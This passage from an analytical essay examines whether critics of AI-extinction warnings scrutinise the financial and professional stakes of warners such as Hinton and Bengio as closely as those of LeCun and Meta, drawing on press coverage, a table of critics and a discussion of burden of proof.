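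Ng's accusation is narrower. 80 Level's *Google Brain Founder* quotes him as saying that fear of extinction has become "a weapon for lobbyists" who want laws that would damage the open-source community. He worried most about a licensing system for AI, which he thought "would crush innovation". According to VentureBeat, he wrote in his newsletter that his greatest fear for AI's future was that overhyped risks would let lobbyists get stifling rules enacted.

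Ng was accusing large technology companies, and in these remarks he doesn't name Hinton or Bengio or say that any scientist was profiting. Hinton still took the comment as a challenge to his own warnings, and Business Insider reported that LeCun sided with Ng, so within days a charge against companies had become an argument among three scientists.

Ng described a contest between large companies and open source. Meta, one of the largest companies, was on the open-source side for its own business reasons, which Ng doesn't mention in the remarks that 80 Level quotes. The other large companies weren't all spreading fear, either. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had told Wired that summer that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of AI as capable as people. Ng has an interest too, because he runs a fund that builds AI start-ups, and free models lower their costs. I found no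 comment from Ng on LeCun's stake.

Jordan is the most interesting case because he was asked directly about the two prizewinners. In his October 2026 interview with Cerf, he saw financial motives almost everywhere else. He said OpenAI and Anthropic like to talk about protecting humanity because it will give them "a ready-made excuse" when they are listed on the stock market. If they miss a quarterly target, he said, they can tell shareholders they were busy saving the world. He called their requests for regulation "theater" and said the companies want total control over how governments regulate them.

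When Cerf asked why Hinton and Bengio were amplifying the warnings, Jordan stopped talking about money. He said Bengio was "a little different" because he works directly on safety. He complained that Hinton "has never created a company that offers real services for real people".

People who defend Hinton usually count his lack of a business as a reason to trust him, while Jordan counts it as a lack of experience. Both may be right, since someone who has never had to make a product work for customers has less to sell and may also know less about how engineers keep products safe. But this shows that Jordan wasn't judging Hinton and Bengio by what they stood to gain. Bengio has an organisation to fund and Hinton doesn't, so a test of motives should have made Jordan warier of Bengio.

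Jordan also objects to the substance of Hinton's argument, but he overstates his objection. He says Hinton believes that we know how the brain works, can rebuild it in silicon, can copy it at will and can combine what all the copies learn, which leads to superintelligence. Jordan says none of these steps is credible, yet developers already combine what many copies learn. And Hinton became alarmed in 2023 because he suspected that computers learn better than brains do, which is almost the reverse of thinking that we have copied the brain. Jordan could still be right that none of this leads to superintelligence, but he doesn't say why in the interview.

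Jordan doesn't mention LeCun in that answer, so again I found no sign that he applies the same test to LeCun. It would be unfair to make much of this, because Cerf hadn't asked about LeCun. Jordan also agrees with LeCun on several points, including that superintelligence is science fiction and that bad engineering was mostly to blame for the attack on Hugging Face, so he may have little reason to wonder why LeCun holds those views.

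### Schneier and Sanders on belief as an investment

Only two of the six name both Hinton and Bengio and attribute a stake to them. In Schneier on Security's *AI Risks*, a 2023 essay that first appeared in the New York Times, Schneier and Sanders write that the pair "appear deeply invested" in believing that AI's abilities have no limit. They mean that the two men have invested belief and pride, having spent years fighting critics who doubted that computers could ever imitate the mind.

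This is a plausible stake, but it can't explain why Hinton and Bengio fear AI, because LeCun has it too. He fought the same critics for as long as they did. Only a year earlier, according to VentureBeat, he and Hinton had both argued against Gary Marcus and others who said that deep learning had "hit a wall". LeCun also expects machines to match people at everything eventually. Pride in deep learning may lead a scientist to expect a great deal from it, but he could just as well expect great benefits. (Schneier and Sanders also credit Hinton and Bengio with creating ChatGPT, which neither of them did.)

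Schneier and Sanders don't mention LeCun in the essay, but they do question his employer's motives. They write that Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg were asking for rules that would be expensive to follow and would probably protect the leading companies from start-ups. They also mention that large American companies had lobbied to exempt their general-purpose models from the strictest European rules.

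The second observation describes Meta better than the first. Within a year Meta was lobbying against California's SB 1047. The bill set the same duties for open and closed models, but developers of open ones would have found them harder to meet. Anyone who relied on the passage about Zuckerberg would have thought that Meta wanted regulation and that LeCun was defying his employer by opposing it. So a critic can examine a company's interests and still misjudge which claims serve them.

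Schneier and Sanders are the most even-handed of the six, perhaps because they belong to neither side. They agree with a third group, which cares most about harms AI is already causing, such as biased policing and badly paid work. They also have a policy stake, since they want governments to develop public AI as a counterweight to the companies.

### A complaint about silence

Margaret Mitchell, who used to lead Google's AI ethics team, was upset that Hinton hadn't spoken out during his ten years in a powerful position at Google, especially after the company forced out her colleague Timnit Gebru in 2020. She was criticizing his silence, though people sometimes count her complaint among the attacks on his motives. It appeared in an Associated Press report that Fortune carried in May 2023, two days after news broke that Hinton had left Google. Gebru had been studying the harms of large language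 models before they became commercial products. Google later forced out Mitchell as well.

Mitchell says that Hinton ignored discrimination, hate speech and fake pornography "to worry about something farther off". She doesn't suggest that he gained anything from warning about extinction. If her complaint involves a personal stake at all, it is his job at Google, which may have kept him quiet about the company. That would be a reason to trust him more after he left. It would also support the suspicion that company scientists avoid subjects that embarrass their employers, which applies at least as much to LeCun's twelve years at Meta.

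Her complaint also calls Hinton's judgement into question, even if he is independent. If he overlooked harms that colleagues were describing to Google at the time, he may be a poor guide to which dangers deserve attention first. He could reply that human extinction would be worse than all the other dangers combined, but whether it should come first also depends on how likely it is.

The same report says that LeCun works for Meta and that Bengio was the only one of the three who hadn't taken a job with a technology giant. It also quotes Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, calling talk of extinction harmful and "detached from the reality" of what the models can do. It mentions in passing that Hinton had invested in Cohere, but nobody in the article asks how his warnings might affect that investment. It doesn't mention that Mitchell had joined Hugging Face, which hosts open models.

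### The test in reverse

People who suspect LeCun because of his ties to Meta should also be asked whether they consider what those who warn about AI risk stand to gain.

The jibe about Meta's "skin in the AI game" in PC Gamer's *Will AI grow so powerful it can threaten us?* appears only in the headline, and the article hardly supports it. The writer, James Bentley, summarizes LeCun's prizes and his comparison of AI to a cat, then says that people worry about art and politics as well as killer robots. He doesn't say what Meta would gain if the public stayed calm about AI, or how.

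Bentley doesn't examine the commercial interests of people who warn about AI either, even those of Elon Musk, whose stake is among the most obvious. He describes a quarrel from that May in which LeCun doubted Musk's promises about his AI company, xAI. Musk has warned about AI for years, and in 2023 he signed the letter calling for a six-month pause on the most powerful systems. That same year, he was starting xAI to build such systems.

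80 Level's *Chief Meta Researcher Describes Concerns Over AI as "Complete BS"* was blunter about the same interview, saying that LeCun had "a vested financial interest in the advancement of AI" and that the conflict of interest was "just too apparent to ignore". It noted that he had praised AI for making Meta money. About a year earlier, the site had reported Ng's accusation against the technology giants under the line "Fearmongering is useful for business."

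So 80 Level questioned both sides, but its two articles are hard to reconcile. If fear is good for AI businesses, a man with a financial interest in AI should be spreading it, and if calm is good for them, the giants Ng described were acting against their own interests. Both charges can be true only if they concern different companies, such as one that sells access to a closed model and wants its rivals licensed, and another that gives its models away and wants governments to leave it alone. 80 Level doesn't draw that distinction. Many of its readers are artists who fear losing work to AI, which may be why the site was quick to suspect the industry both times.

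David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, comes closer to examining Meta's interest. Commenting on a public debate in June 2023 in which LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against Bengio and Max Tegmark, he thought people were giving LeCun and Meta too much credit. He pointed to Facebook's role in the violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar, over which it faced a $150 billion lawsuit, and to criticism of Instagram's effect on teenage girls. He also gave an economic reason for distrust, which was that safety from extinction is a common good, so companies "should be expected to undersupply it".

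To illustrate his point, suppose a precaution costs a company $1 billion and lowers the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one percentage point. The precaution is worth $10 billion to the world. But if the company would bear only 1% of the damage, the precaution is worth only $100 million to the company, which will not pay for it even if everyone there is honest and careful.

Krueger's argument is better than a remark about skin in the game because it explains how the interest works. But executives would die in an extinction too, so those who believe in the danger have a strong personal reason to prevent it. The argument also doesn't show that the danger exists, only that if it does, companies will probably spend too little on preventing it. That is as true of Anthropic, whose chief executive warns about catastrophe, as it was of Meta.

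In his comment, he doesn't mention what people who warn about AI risk gain from doing so. He was advising Bengio's side on how to win the next debate, so he wasn't trying to be neutral. He also did his doctorate at Mila, the institute Bengio founded. A reader who thinks twelve years at Meta influenced LeCun should at least wonder whether several years at Mila influenced the commenter.

Two other writers mention LeCun's interests more gently. One is Lance Ulanoff, in TechRadar's *AI is not the problem but regulation might be a big one*. LeCun had told Wired in late 2023 that a few companies on America's West Coast shouldn't control AI. Ulanoff called this ironic because LeCun worked for a big West Coast company, then guessed that LeCun was thinking of OpenAI and moved on. He identified Hinton as a former Google scientist but didn't ask about Hinton's interests.

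The sharpest press remark on AMI Labs concerns business rather than extinction. In June 2026 LeCun told CNBC that Musk's xAI was "kind of a failure" and warned that AI companies faced a "big bubble explosion" unless they raised their prices. Constantin (2026), in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*, gave the obvious reply in the headline, "He's also selling the alternative." The motive test applies well here, because investors who expect the LLM companies to collapse need somewhere else to put their money, and AMI has pitched itself as that alternative since it was founded. AMI's business has no such direct connection to his views on extinction, and Constantin doesn't claim one.

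### Where the critics stand

The table classifies these people and outlets based on the passages described above. A critic counts as questioning the warners' stakes even if the accusation is about companies or paid experts rather than Hinton and Bengio.

| | Questions LeCun's stake or his company's | None found |
|---|---|---|
| Questions warners' stakes | Schneier and Sanders (Meta only); 80 Level (in separate articles) | Andreessen; Ng; Jordan |
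| None found | PC Gamer; Krueger; TechRadar; Constantin | Margaret Mitchell |

Three of the six critics who question the stakes of people who warn about AI risk also question LeCun's or Meta's. Most of the critics who question LeCun's stakes ignore those of the people giving the warnings. Andreessen, Ng and Jordan all agree with LeCun that fears of extinction are overblown, and Krueger agrees with Bengio. Like most people, they seem to look for hidden motives in those they think are wrong, and not in those they think are right.

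The table also gives little support to the idea that critics constantly accuse Hinton and Bengio of gaining from their warnings. Andreessen and Ng don't name them. Jordan discusses both and mentions neither money nor fame. Schneier and Sanders accuse them only of believing too strongly in their own work. The people these critics accuse of profiting from fear are chief executives, lobbyists, professional safety experts and, in Jordan's case, a young man who had just resigned from Anthropic. People who make this accusation against Hinton and Bengio are often repeating one that was made against someone else.

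But the sample is very small and isn't random. Schneier and Sanders wrote one essay together, so the six critics amount to five independent cases. In three of these, the critic questions neither LeCun's stake nor Meta's. Even in a random sample, three out of five would be consistent with anywhere from about 15% to 95% of all such critics questioning neither. The result can't show that critics in general have a double standard.

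It also can't show what any of these people think. Ng may have strong views about Meta's motives that he didn't mention to an Australian newspaper. A journalist's choice of questions also matters, as it did for Jordan. Most of these texts date from 2023 or 2024, before LeCun had AMI or Bengio had LawZero, so they provide little evidence of how the same critics would treat the stakes the two men have now.

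A different choice of critics could easily have produced another pattern. Jensen Huang, whose company now owns part of AMI, would have qualified, as would Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter about the people and money behind fears of AI. Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, have all criticized warnings about extinction, and they are at least as suspicious of large technology companies as of the people giving those warnings. Adding those three might well have filled the top left of the table.

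### Does LeCun's visible employer excuse the critics?

Critics who examine only the warners' ties aren't necessarily being unfair. They could argue that reporting those ties tells readers something new, while LeCun's are already well known. Business Insider, TechRadar, PC Gamer, 80 Level and Fortune all gave his Meta job when they reported his views, and three years later Forlini identified him by both his old post and his new company. Hinton's investment in Cohere, by contrast, was mentioned only briefly in a sentence about somebody else, and few readers could name the donors behind an AI safety institute.

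This defence has some merit, especially for grants, but it works poorly for Hinton and Bengio in 2023, when most of these critics were writing. Hinton had no employer then, and Bengio worked for a university. LawZero, with its government money, was founded two years later. Andreessen's own tie was the least visible of the relevant ties in his essay.

Readers also learn much less from a job title than they might think. "Meta's chief AI scientist" is both a disclosure and a credential, but many people will hear only the credential. They won't learn from it that Meta was giving its models away, that this put pressure on its rivals' businesses, or that some proposed laws would have made giving them away harder. Without those facts, they can't work out which of LeCun's claims to doubt, and they may doubt all of them equally, including his criticism of LLMs, which was inconvenient for Meta.

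A Korean report on LeCun's visit to Seoul in October 2026 is a good example. The reporter, 박, introduces him as the chairman of AMI Labs and ends by saying that he founded it after leaving Meta. In between, LeCun says that robots will need a completely new kind of AI that predicts what to do next. The report names both companies, but 박 doesn't mention that AMI is trying to build and sell this kind of AI. A reader who didn't already know that would take LeCun's remark for disinterested advice.

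Examining someone's interests can also reveal things that a job title doesn't. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014, hoping to persuade him to tone down his warnings about AI, and brought along some of Facebook's leading researchers, including LeCun. Zuckerberg worried that lawmakers would come to see Facebook's new work on AI as harmful. If Metz is right, LeCun's employer wanted to keep lawmakers calm ten years before it had a bill like SB 1047 to fight, and thought LeCun could help. This doesn't show that LeCun changed his opinion to please Zuckerberg.

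### Do people who want new laws deserve more suspicion?

Another defence is that the warners should have to prove their case because they are asking governments for tests, licences or a pause, all of which would limit what other people may do. LeCun, on this view, only wants to be left alone. Andreessen complains that some warners ask for extreme restrictions on the ground that nobody can rule out a catastrophe, and he reasonably asks what evidence would prove them wrong.

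But a burden of proof is about evidence. If people who warn of AI risk need stronger evidence than LeCun does, critics should examine their evidence more strictly, though not necessarily their finances. If an engineer says a bridge is unsafe and an official refuses to close it, it would be odd to investigate only the engineer's finances, since the official may have taken money from the toll company.

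Opposing a law is also a policy demand. In Seoul, LeCun argued against slowing AI development, and he had earlier asked a president and a state to reject or soften particular rules. Andreessen wanted big companies to be free to build AI "as fast and aggressively as they can", with governments using AI to defend against its misuse. Large sums depend on whether governments agree to these requests. Ng seems to recognise that opposing regulation means choosing a policy. He said that thoughtful regulation would be better than none, but that no regulation would be better than what many countries were planning. Each of those three options needs evidence.

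Putting the burden on whoever wants a new law makes sense when the world will stay roughly the same if nobody acts, but AI companies are changing it quickly without needing anyone's vote. A more sensible rule would depend on how much harm would follow if each side were wrong. If the warners are wrong, the world may lose some years of medical and economic progress, and a few companies may end up with too much power. If LeCun is wrong, the loss could be permanent. That leaves no excuse for checking only one side's motives, though it doesn't settle the matter in the warners' favour, since a tiny enough risk wouldn't justify a large sacrifice and a bad law can be very hard to repeal.

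A better defence is that critics, like trial lawyers, only have to question the other side's witnesses. Andreessen can look into the warners while Krueger looks into Meta, and the public gets both. This works only if the same people hear both critics and the critics have comparable resources. But Andreessen is a billionaire investor whose essay became famous, and Krueger was writing a comment under somebody else's post.
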